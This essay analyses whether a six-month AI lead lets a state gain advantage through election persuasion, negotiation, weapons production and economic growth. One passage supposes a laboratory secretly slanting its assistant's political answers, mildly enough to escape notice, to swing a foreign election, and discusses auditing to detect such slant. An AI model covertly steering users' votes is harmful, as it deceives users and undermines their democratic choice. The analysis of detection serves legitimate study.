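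Another texting firm claims that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. But the firm also reports 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about one conversation per hundred texts.

Suppose State C, a neutral democracy, lets B's navy use its ports, and a challenger in C's election promises to close them. Ten million people will vote, and the challenger is 40,000 votes behind. Each voter who switches sides narrows the gap by two votes, so A needs just over 20,000 people to switch.

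switched votes = people contacted × share who listen × share who switch × share of the effect left on polling day × share left after counter-messaging

For a texting campaign, the assumptions are:

- A texts 5 million voters a month before the election, and 1 per cent reply and listen.
- Of those who listen, 4 per cent switch. This treats the 3.9-point shift towards Harris as if it were a change in votes, which is generous, because someone who warms slightly to a candidate may still vote for the other one.
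- After a month, 40 per cent of the effect is left. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured 36 to 42 per cent.
- The other side cancels half of what remains. Professional canvassers had about half of AI's effect, so this is roughly what they would achieve if they reached the same voters.

| | Texting campaign | Slanted assistant, 2026 levels of use | Slanted assistant, wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
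| People contacted | 5,000,000 | 400,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Share who listen | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Share who switch | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Effect left on polling day | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Left after counter-messaging | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Switched votes | 400 | 4,000 | 25,000 |

The texting campaign persuades 400 people, a fiftieth of what A needs. Ten times more computing power might make a chatbot about a sixth more persuasive. If A's lead gave it that improvement, the total would rise to roughly 470. A would gain far more by reaching more people than by having a better model.

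A might do better by getting the challenger's existing supporters to vote. If all 50,000 people who replied were supporters, and a chat raised their turnout by 20 points, as much as it raised petition signing, the challenger would gain 10,000 votes, a quarter of the gap. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition online, many of these people would have voted anyway, and the other side can use chatbots to mobilise its own supporters.

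### Influence through everyday assistants

The other two columns of the table assume that A's laboratory runs a popular assistant in C and secretly slants its answers. The example assumes that all users listen, because they come to the assistant with questions. It also assumes that they ask in the last few days, so the effect has no time to fade. It sets the share who switch at only 2 per cent because the slant has to be mild enough to escape notice.

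The figure of 400,000 assumes that 8 per cent of voters ask a chatbot about the election and half of them use A's. The 8 per cent comes from a Pew survey of Americans in October 2026, as described in an Arabic newspaper article, Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. The resulting 4,000 switched votes would decide the election only if the margin were below 0.08 percentage points. If a quarter of C's voters consulted A's assistant, the slant could decide the election in the example.

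That level of use is plausible, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. But A's reach would come mainly from years of winning customers, and only partly from its six-month lead. Winning those customers may also make C dependent on A's companies. A's government would also need the laboratory's cooperation, and a single leaked instruction could expose the operation.

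Many users already want political advice. In a Yale study that Asharq Al-Awsat also describes, 36 per cent of about 2,500 regular chatbot users asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of five chatbots. All five at first declined to recommend a candidate, but four recommended one after a prompt or two, such as a claim to be in a hurry.

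Matching voters to candidates who share their views shows that some people would let an assistant influence their vote, though it is very different from steering them towards the provider's choice. Campaigns already exploit this without owning the assistant, by writing web pages for chatbots to find and repeat. B could do the same to put its own arguments into the answers of A's assistant.

Sceptics point out that the experiments paid people for their attention. The example allows for this by assuming that only 1 per cent of people reply, but those who do may be easier or harder to persuade than the average participant. Phone companies and messaging platforms could also block A's accounts. Rules requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI may help less, because research cited in the debater paper found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

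Small effects from AI persuasion might add up to a large one if people talk to the same assistant every day for years. Nobody has yet measured whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect or whether users get used to them.

Regular audits could detect a slant. For *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (CITP Blog, 2026), Princeton researchers had people in five American states ask political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts before and after the November election. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT named a preferred candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 afterwards. On a scale from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), its average slant on a fixed set of news questions was −0.93 before and −0.92 after, steady enough that a sudden change would stand out.

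If A were influencing opinion at scale through its assistant, the assistant would start to favour A's position on the island while other companies' assistants did not. Opinion would then shift among its users but not among similar people who used other assistants. The best test of a texting campaign is to leave out a random group of voters and compare how they vote with how the rest vote. Counts of messages and replies don't show whether the campaign changed votes.

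### Officials and negotiators

A might instead try to persuade the few people in B who can give up the island. The experiments are a poor guide to this, because their participants texted with a stranger for 14 minutes and had no stake in the outcome and no advisers. A would need access to B's foreign minister and the minister's trust, but officials in a dispute have good reason to distrust anything the other side sends them. A's envoy would also have to speak at human speed in a meeting, and AI lost its advantage over coached debaters in the experiments when it was limited to that speed.

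A's own negotiators already trust their government, so A can give them AI advice immediately. A model could search a long draft for loopholes, compare hundreds of possible packages and rehearse B's likely replies. Advising negotiators is probably the most practical diplomatic use of the lead, although the coached debaters gained little from practising with AI.

Bargaining experiments have found little evidence that the more capable model gets the better deal. In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents bargained over supply contracts, and each side had private information. The agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible joint gain, before subtracting losses from delay. They took about three rounds, against 1.25 in a theoretical benchmark, and lost 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gain to the delay.

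The company that made a model was a more reliable predictor of who gained than the model's capability. Instructions on how patient to be mattered most, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the agents split the gain. B could change such an instruction in minutes. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that the language models in its trading game accepted most offers, which is a reason for caution about leaving the decision to a model.

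### Why skill cannot remove a conflict of interest

A deal is possible only if both sides prefer it to having no deal. Suppose B would not sell the island for less than $100 billion and A would not pay more than $70 billion. No price suits both, so even a brilliant negotiator could not find one.

A good negotiator might find a different deal. If A mainly fears missiles on the island, it might pay up to $50 billion for a ban on them, and B might accept as little as $20 billion. Any price in between benefits both. A's negotiator could save it up to $30 billion by bringing the price down towards B's minimum, but B would still own the island.

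If A credibly threatens war, B must weigh each offer against fighting rather than against peacefully keeping the island. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war is so destructive that rivals should nearly always have some deal they both prefer to it. They may fail to reach that deal because each side hides its strength or exaggerates its resolve. A's model could help by estimating what B would really accept, and B might let a neutral inspector confirm some of the facts.

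Fearon also identified a problem that better information does not solve. B may turn down an otherwise acceptable offer because holding the island would put A in a stronger position to demand something else. A can promise to stop there, but no court could enforce the promise. B would need some other protection, such as enough forces nearby to deter A from making a second demand.

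## From new designs to fielded forces

If State B will not give up the island in a deal, State A could build a force able to take it. A's model can already design a drone for that force, but A still has to test the drone, make thousands of copies, train crews and keep them supplied. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American weapons programmes for Congress, measures how long a programme takes to reach *initial operational capability*, when some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. This is also a sensible endpoint for measuring the conversion lag.

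### Where the time goes

North American Aviation finished the first airframe of the P-51 Mustang fighter 102 days after signing a contract with Britain in May 1940. The Royal Air Force first flew the aircraft in combat in May 1942. An instant design would have saved less than four of those 24 months, because the rest went to flight tests, setting up a production line, shipping and training.

New weapons still go through similar stages. The examples in the table come mostly from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) and Generous and colleagues. Doctrine means an armed force's agreed ways of fighting.

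| Stage | What AI can shorten | What still takes time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Searching for ideas, running simulations | Making and measuring real samples | AI found nearly 400,000 stable compounds, over a century's work at the old rate |
| Design | Drawings and calculations | Settling what the weapon must do | A new American surveillance ship had about 20% of its functional design in January 2026 |
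| Testing | Simulated trials, analysis of results | Flights, firings and repairs | Initial testing of the Navy's MQ-25 drone will end 26 months late |
| Production | Planning, inspection, control of machines | Factories, tools and materials | American firms delivered 13,440 small drones in about five months |
| Training | Simulators, individual teaching | Practice with real equipment | Weeks for a small-drone pilot, about two years for a fighter pilot |
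| Doctrine | War games, comparison of plans | Changing habits and units | Ukraine created a separate drone branch in 2024, two years after Russia's invasion |
| Supply | Forecasts, search for substitutes | Making and moving parts | Two American submarines arrived over three years late in 2025, partly for lack of materials |

Research and design have the most to gain from AI. Generous and colleagues compare scientific progress and weapons development to two clocks that used to keep roughly the same time. AI now speeds up scientific progress much more than weapons development. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

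Suppose a weapon takes 132 months and research and design account for 40 per cent of that. If AI makes those two stages ten times faster, the total falls to about 84 months. If they took no time at all, that would save only another five months. Any further large saving has to come from testing, production and the later stages.

A good model could help there too by designing a drone that is easy to make. It might replace a scarce motor with a common one, or reduce the number of parts so that a car factory could assemble the drone. A would gain more from a slightly worse drone it could build quickly than from the best one its model could design.

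### The slow end

GAO's assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. Among the major ones, 43 have reached initial operational capability, after an average of 132 months (11 years), and another 17 are expected to take an average of 149 months. The overall average is just over 12 years. The Military Times headline *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) is misleading, because 12 years is the total delivery time, not the delay.

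The average probably overstates how long A's drone would take, because GAO selects expensive programmes, and expensive weapons tend to be complicated. But the average for finished programmes leaves out failures. The US Army cancelled its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development, and the Navy cut a planned class of 20 frigates to two.

The Pentagon has a faster route that aims to finish within five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technologies. Shelby Oakley, a director at GAO, told reporters that this is why weapons do not arrive any faster. A could easily make the same mistake, because when a model produces hundreds of promising ideas, it is tempting to start programmes before any of those ideas works reliably.

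The services began to reform their acquisition policies in 2025. In December 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* still reported an average acquisition time of 12 years, and found that the reforms only partly followed the practices of leading companies. One reason was reluctance to let managers make trade-offs between the related programmes they oversee.

The first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, is near the slow end of the range. Construction formally began in 2020. Generous and colleagues gave 2031 as the completion date, but GAO reports an official estimate of delivery in March 2029 and initial capability in October 2030. More recently, Gossrow (2026), in *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery*, reports that work rates have more than doubled. Defense Daily's *Delivering First Columbia-class Sub By 2028 Still Hard But More Achievable*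 reports that the Navy's submarine chief thinks delivery in 2028 is still difficult but more achievable than before.

Even a 2028 delivery would mean about eight years of construction. GAO describes one physical reason construction is hard to speed up. As workers fill a hull with equipment, they have less room to move, so doing jobs in the wrong order can cause long delays. Better planning software could improve the order, but space inside the hull would still be limited.

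Shipyards can still improve. Gossrow (2026), in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%*, reports a large fall in maintenance delays, with ten submarines delivered or returned to the fleet in 12 months. But in June 2025 American yards were building only one Virginia-class attack submarine a year, half the Navy's goal, mainly because of late materials and a shortage of experienced workers.

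### The fast end

American industry in the 1940s is the classic case of rapid military production. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, completed its first bombers there in the autumn of 1942 and was building one an hour in 1944. The first Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel, took about eight months to build, but shipyards later averaged about six weeks per ship.

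These gains came from building the same design repeatedly in the world's largest manufacturing economy. Even with millions more people at work, the country needed two to three years to approach full output.

Ukraine has moved faster with a much simpler weapon. Pilots steer first-person-view drones through an onboard camera, and many of the drones destroy themselves on impact. Ukraine's defence ministry put national capacity at 20,000 a month in 2024 and 200,000 a month in early 2025. One maker, Grim Tech, now claims to deliver up to 350,000 drones a month, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. When Russian jamming improves, makers often change software or radio frequencies within weeks. They can do this because crews at the front quickly tell them what has stopped working.

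The Pentagon has tried to copy this pace. It announced the Replicator programme in August 2023 and promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had reportedly delivered hundreds.

A second effort, Drone Dominance, began in December 2025. The War Department describes it as a two-year, $1.1 billion programme. Companies compete in rounds called Gauntlets, and the winners receive orders. Under the original plan, described in the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, orders were to grow from 30,000 drones in the first round to 150,000 in the last.

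The first round showed how hard it is to produce at that scale. After more than five months, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones, although the Pentagon had wanted all of them within four and a half months (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Only three of the 11 companies had finished, and some of the delivered drones were still waiting for inspection.

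Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of non-Chinese motors, batteries, chips and other parts, since American law bars Chinese parts from these drones. Owen West, who heads the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, had warned senators that the first order might strain American component makers.

The drones improved much faster than the supply of parts. In the first Gauntlet, early in 2026, only 24 per cent of drones reached 10 kilometres. About six months later, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The entrants and the test site had changed, so the difference does not reflect progress alone.

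The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more drones, including 14,000 from the leading firm, Neros. It expects its drone competition to end in autumn 2027, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). The Pentagon's target has fallen from more than 300,000 drones to more than 200,000.

The Pentagon also pays more per drone than Ukraine does. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon started at $5,000 per drone and hopes to get below $2,000, while it estimates that Ukraine pays between $500 and $1,500.

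### The timing sum for four kinds of weapon

These cases give rough ranges for A's conversion lag. For drones, the low end is close to the time Drone Dominance took to deliver its first 13,440 drones, and the high end is the 36 months in the first section's hardware case. For missiles, aircraft and ships, the low ends assume an urgent programme with few new technologies.

The table keeps A's six-month lead and assumes B has no counter. Its last two columns show A's window if B takes a third less time than A to convert, or a third more.

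| Kind of weapon | A's conversion lag | Window if B needs a third less time (months) | Window if B needs a third more time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on existing platforms | 1–12 months | 6 to 2 | 6 to 10 |
| Cheap drones | 9–36 months | 3 to −6 | 9 to 18 |
| New missiles or aircraft | 4–12 years | −10 to −42 | 22 to 54 |
| Ships or submarines | 5–12 years | −14 to −42 | 26 to 54 |

If B needs a third less time, A gets a window only from projects it can finish within 18 months. On slower projects, the difference in building speed matters more than the six-month lead. A state that takes eight years to build an aircraft gains or loses 32 months if its rival needs a third more time or a third less.

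The best military use of a short lead is therefore to improve the software on existing platforms. A new targeting program can improve missiles that A already owns, and A can update it as its model improves. The drones' motors and airframes are fixed when production begins, but A can keep updating their software after they are built. That software could stay six months ahead of B's as long as A's AI keeps the same lead.

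### Faster factories

The number of weapons A needs affects which state finishes first. Suppose B can design the drone six months after A can, and each state then takes six months to prepare a production line. Once their lines are ready, A builds 1,000 drones a month and B builds about 1,667.

| Drones needed | A finishes | B finishes | A's window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Month 11 | Month 15 | 4 |
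| 15,000 | Month 21 | Month 21 | 0 |
| 30,000 | Month 36 | Month 30 | −6 |
| 60,000 | Month 66 | Month 48 | −18 |

The row for 30,000 drones reproduces the hardware case. A smaller force would give A a period of advantage, but only if 5,000 drones were enough to overwhelm B's defences. B's industrial base limits what A can gain from mass production, because the more weapons A needs, the more time B's factories have to make up for their late start.

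China has this kind of advantage over the United States. The table gives rounded figures for 2024. The shipbuilding shares come from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the robot figures from the International Federation of Robotics.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing output | About 28% | About 17% |
| Share of world commercial shipbuilding | Over 50% | About 0.1% |
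| Industrial robots installed that year | About 295,000 | About 34,000 |

One Chinese company, DJI, makes about 70 per cent of the world's commercial drones. The US Army secretary said in late 2025 that the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year. The shipbuilding gap overstates China's naval advantage, because a yard that builds bulk carriers cannot easily switch to building nuclear submarines. But some Chinese yards build both merchant ships and warships, so commercial orders help pay for docks and workers that the navy can use.

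B may also control parts that A needs. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American drone maker that relied on a Chinese battery supplier. Skydio then limited its customers to one battery per drone. If A's drone depends on B's motors or batteries, B can delay production by withholding them, without building anything itself. A could stockpile parts before revealing the design, or pay for new suppliers years before it needed them.

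### Weapons that are hard to copy

Fast factories help B only if B can make the weapon at all. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component can interfere with others in ways that engineers discover only by building and testing.

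Much of the necessary knowledge therefore lies in the experience of teams and suppliers, and a spy who steals the drawings does not get it. Gilli and Gilli contrast Germany's quick success in matching HMS *Dreadnought* with China's slower attempt to match the American F-22 fighter. China's J-20 entered service in 2017 with Russian engines, although Chinese engineers had been working on a comparable engine for decades.

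Simple weapons are much easier to copy. The United States created its LUCAS attack drone by reverse-engineering Iran's Shahed, and sent a unit with LUCAS drones to the Middle East before its war with Iran began, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

A must therefore choose between weapons it can field soon and weapons B would be slow to match. A can field a cheap drone soon, but B can copy the drone and outproduce A. A new stealth aircraft might take B an extra decade to match, but A would first need many years to field it. The ideal weapon for A would combine ordinary hardware with software that B could not steal or reproduce for six months.

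AI could weaken Gilli and Gilli's argument that complex weapons are hard to copy, which they made before models could give detailed engineering advice. If a model can diagnose why a turbine blade keeps cracking, B may need fewer years of trial and error. B would still have to make the blades and run the engines until they wear out.

### Robots that build robots

A might overcome B's production advantage if robots could build factories and more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide this process into stages. They argue that physical output could rise tenfold within a few years in the first stage, when AI directs human workers. In the next stage, robots also do the physical work, and the whole system could double about once a year.

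The one-year estimate assumes that AI can do all the mental work and robots can do everything human hands now do, without any radically new physical technology. The essay also considers doubling in days or weeks, but that would require something like machines that assemble products from molecules.

A's head start in robots has to make up for B's larger base. If both bases grow at the same rate once they start, the required lead is:

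lead needed = doubling time × log₂(B's base ÷ A's base)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings A needs to catch up. The table's nine-to-one case is roughly the ratio of Chinese to American robot installations in 2024.

| Doubling time | Lead needed if B's base is 5/3 of A's | Lead needed if B's base is nine times A's |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 38 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 10 months |
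| 1 month | 1 month | 3 months |

With a one-year doubling time, six months of growth would multiply A's base by only 1.4, leaving A behind in both cases. If robots doubled every three months, a six-month lead would be enough to close the smaller gap, but closing the nine-to-one gap would require them to double in less than two months. A could do better if its AI also made its robots double faster than B's.

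A doubling time of one year has some historical support. American military aircraft production doubled four times between 1940 and 1944. But aircraft makers could draw on existing steel, power stations and car factories, and take workers from other industries. A self-reproducing robot industry also has to expand its own mines, power supply and chip factories, or its growth will stop when one of them runs short.

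### Testing, trust and human control

A weapon that leaves the factory may still be too unreliable to use. If a drone completes n test flights without a serious failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 divided by n. They would need about 300 such flights to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. The second Gauntlet involved 1,858 flights across 23 models, or about 81 flights each. Even if a model had no serious failures in 81 flights, engineers could conclude only that its failure rate was below about 4 per cent.

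A 4 per cent failure rate may be acceptable for an expendable drone if failure means missing its target, but it would be far too high if failure meant attacking a civilian ferry. Computers can run millions of simulated flights, but these help only if the simulation includes the conditions that cause real failures. A new version of the software may also behave differently, so some old test results may no longer apply. A's newest model, which gives it the largest advantage, has had the least testing.

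B might accept more risk to catch up. If A spends six months on tests that B skips, the two states could field their drones at the same time. B's drones would be more likely to fail, but A could not be sure of that before the fighting started.

Commanders also remember failures. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board called for more human oversight. At first, A's officers would probably want a person to approve each drone attack, which would slow the attack and require communication links that B could jam.

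An agreement with B could also limit automation. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than the position that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (BusinessLIVE, *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree*, 2024).

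TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or be monitored. As Bessent worded it, the understanding would hardly delay a planned landing on the island, because a president could approve the operation and the drones might then choose their own targets. It could matter more in defence, where A might want its systems to launch a large counterattack before anyone had time to approve it. A would have little way of knowing whether B had allowed its own systems to do the same.

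## Turning a lead into a larger economy

State A could also use its lead to make its whole economy more productive. A richer state can afford more weapons, give more aid and hurt a rival more by cutting off trade. Here, the conversion lag is the time between a model becoming able to do a job and national output rising. Evidence from 2026 suggests that much of the gain is lost before it reaches national output.

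### From faster work to more output

Programmers adopted AI early, so software is a good place to look for its effects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete tasks alone.

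| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, probably because people still had to review the code and decide what to publish. Customer demand was another limit, since the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied but total use of new apps did not. The data leave out software that firms write for themselves, so they may miss some of the benefit.

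The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and zero for inputs that people must combine in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it is 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. At a stage where the two had equal weight, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 per cent. A's six-month lead would be worth little in such an office unless the newer model could also do the reviewing.

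Other businesses report a similar gap. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people. Eighty per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had affected their organisation's profits, about the same share as a year earlier. These are people's own estimates, and output may have grown even where profits did not, because competition can force businesses to pass the gains on to customers.

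*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that AI has already raised measured GDP through spending on data centres and equipment, but that economists still debate its effect on productivity. Economists had a similar debate about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists took about 13 more years to agree that information technology had contributed significantly to American growth, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

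Forecasts of the eventual gain vary widely, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites two. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of American labour productivity. Even on Anthropic's estimate, if B made the same gains six months later, A's economy would be only about 0.9 per cent ahead.

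B might also put AI to use as quickly as A does. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, and that the country's lead over others is modest and shrinking. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Microsoft report that ranked the United States 24th in the share of people using generative AI, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, neither of which leads in developing models.

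### How a lead could compound

Technological leads have usually faded as others copied the leader. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an AI lead would grow instead. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI is (x), how widely their economies use it (z) and how much hardware they have to run it (h). These gaps, along with ordinary capital, determine the income gap (y). The gaps are logarithms, so zero means the two sides are equal.

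The leader starts with a temporary boost to technology, deployment and hardware. Once the boost has faded, the yearly changes are:

change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h)

change in h = μ × y + λh × h

The last term in the equation for z applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, meaning the leader lacks the hardware to use AI as widely as it wants. The hardware gap then replaces z in the equation for x, because a country learns only from the AI it runs.

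| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
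| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If λx is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough to make the technology gap self-reinforcing, and the leader keeps pulling further ahead for any values of the other parameters within these ranges. If λx is negative, the lead can still grow in two ways.

One is a loop between deployment and learning. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and people then use the better AI more widely. When hardware is plentiful, the gap grows if

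β × ρ > λx × λz

For the lead to grow, the product of the two feedbacks must exceed the product of the rates at which the gaps normally close. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each halve in about three and a half years if left alone, so that λx and λz are both −0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.04, so the lead grows if β and ρ are both above 0.2.

The other is a loop of reinvestment in hardware. The leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, uses more AI, learns from that use and earns still more. When hardware is scarce, the gap grows if

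β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Here, learning and reinvestment together must outweigh the spread of technology and the closing of the hardware gap. With λx and λh both at −0.2, and learning as strong as the model allows (β = 1), μ must exceed about 0.033, which on Sytsma's scale means investing roughly 3 per cent of GDP a year. He puts global spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 at a few tenths of a per cent of world GDP. This loop therefore requires a very large building programme as well as a good AI model.

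### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from these ranges. Half the runs had fast capital, meaning that investment adjusts to higher productivity at once, and half had slow capital, which builds up gradually through saving. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Length of head start | Lead fades, fast capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
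|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly changes how often the lead fades. In the remaining runs, a little over a quarter of the total, the gap grows but stays below 100-fold. The leader in these runs is on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

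The six-month row only approximates State A's case, because the simulated leader gets a boost in deployment and hardware as well, while A's lead is in AI models alone. The size of the boost varies, and a middling one would put the leader's technology about 28 per cent ahead after six months.

About 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps came from runs with self-reinforcing AI progress, and these gaps took about ten years on average to develop. Reinvestment in hardware produced 80 of the remaining gaps, and the deployment loop produced only two because a hardware shortage soon limits growth in use. A shorter online account of the work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 14.5 years for the runs without self-reinforcement and about three years for the fastest runs with it.

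Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. Under *full-stack denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips, equipment and other supplies, which slows the leader's research and building of hardware. *Ecosystem containment* limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have appeared.

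| Follower's policy | Self-reinforcing AI progress | No self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

In the self-reinforcing runs, the success rate of strong denial rose to about 25 per cent when it began before the gap reached fivefold. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. That conclusion fits the self-reinforcing runs better than the others, where success depended heavily on the strength of denial. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs.

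Denial does poorly against self-reinforcing progress partly because of how Sytsma modeled it. Even strong denial subtracts only 0.06 from λx, which can be as high as 0.5, so progress usually remains self-reinforcing. State B might do better if it controlled a material that State A could not replace.

### Why these percentages are not forecasts

The model draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the runs assume self-reinforcing progress from the start. That choice largely determines the main result, because across all head starts about 78 per cent of the self-reinforcing runs reached a 100-fold gap, against about 5 per cent of the others. A reader who thinks self-reinforcement is less likely can give those runs less weight.

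| Assumed chance of self-reinforcing progress | Chance of a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 62.5% (as in the simulations) | 51% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 10% | 13% |

The other ranges are still unreliable after reweighting. Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has measured β or ρ for advanced AI, and he chose wide ranges to explore possibilities. To set the upper limit for λx, he assumed that a quarter of the extra software progress from automated research would stay with the leader. If rivals copied more of it, the limit would be lower.

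The model's results also depend heavily on the assumption that AI fully replaces human labour, which makes the elasticity of substitution infinite. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.25 in software. An appendix to Sytsma's report shows that a decisive advantage is still possible when AI and people are imperfect substitutes, although diminishing returns weaken the effect of deploying AI while human work still matters. Today's evidence is a poor guide to an economy without human bottlenecks, but A would have to remove those bottlenecks before the model applied to its economy.

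A 100-fold gap would also require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. No large economy has sustained such growth. The equations hold feedback strengths constant and leave out alliances, so they cannot show what happens if the leader runs short of workers or if other countries join forces against it.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

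Sytsma cites Tom Davidson for the more ambitious idea that a country could gain strategic dominance through economic growth alone. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, and a larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one.

A fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in output as growth speeds up, even at equal growth rates. The table assumes that A and B start equal and that B follows A's path six months later.

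| Growth of both economies | A's output as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.01 |
| 30% a year | 1.14 |
| Doubling every year | 1.4 |
| Doubling every three months | 4 |
| Doubling every month | 64 |

A would produce 99 per cent of the two economies' combined output only if both economies doubled about every 27 days, far faster than the yearly doubling that Davidson and Hadshar estimate for robot factories.

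Trade raises the share of world output a country needs before it can outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a trading bloc three times its size and outgrow it. To outgrow the world on its own, a country therefore first needs more than half of world output. The proposed precedent for such a gain in share is Britain, which went from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of world output. The same relative growth would take China from a fifth to two-thirds.

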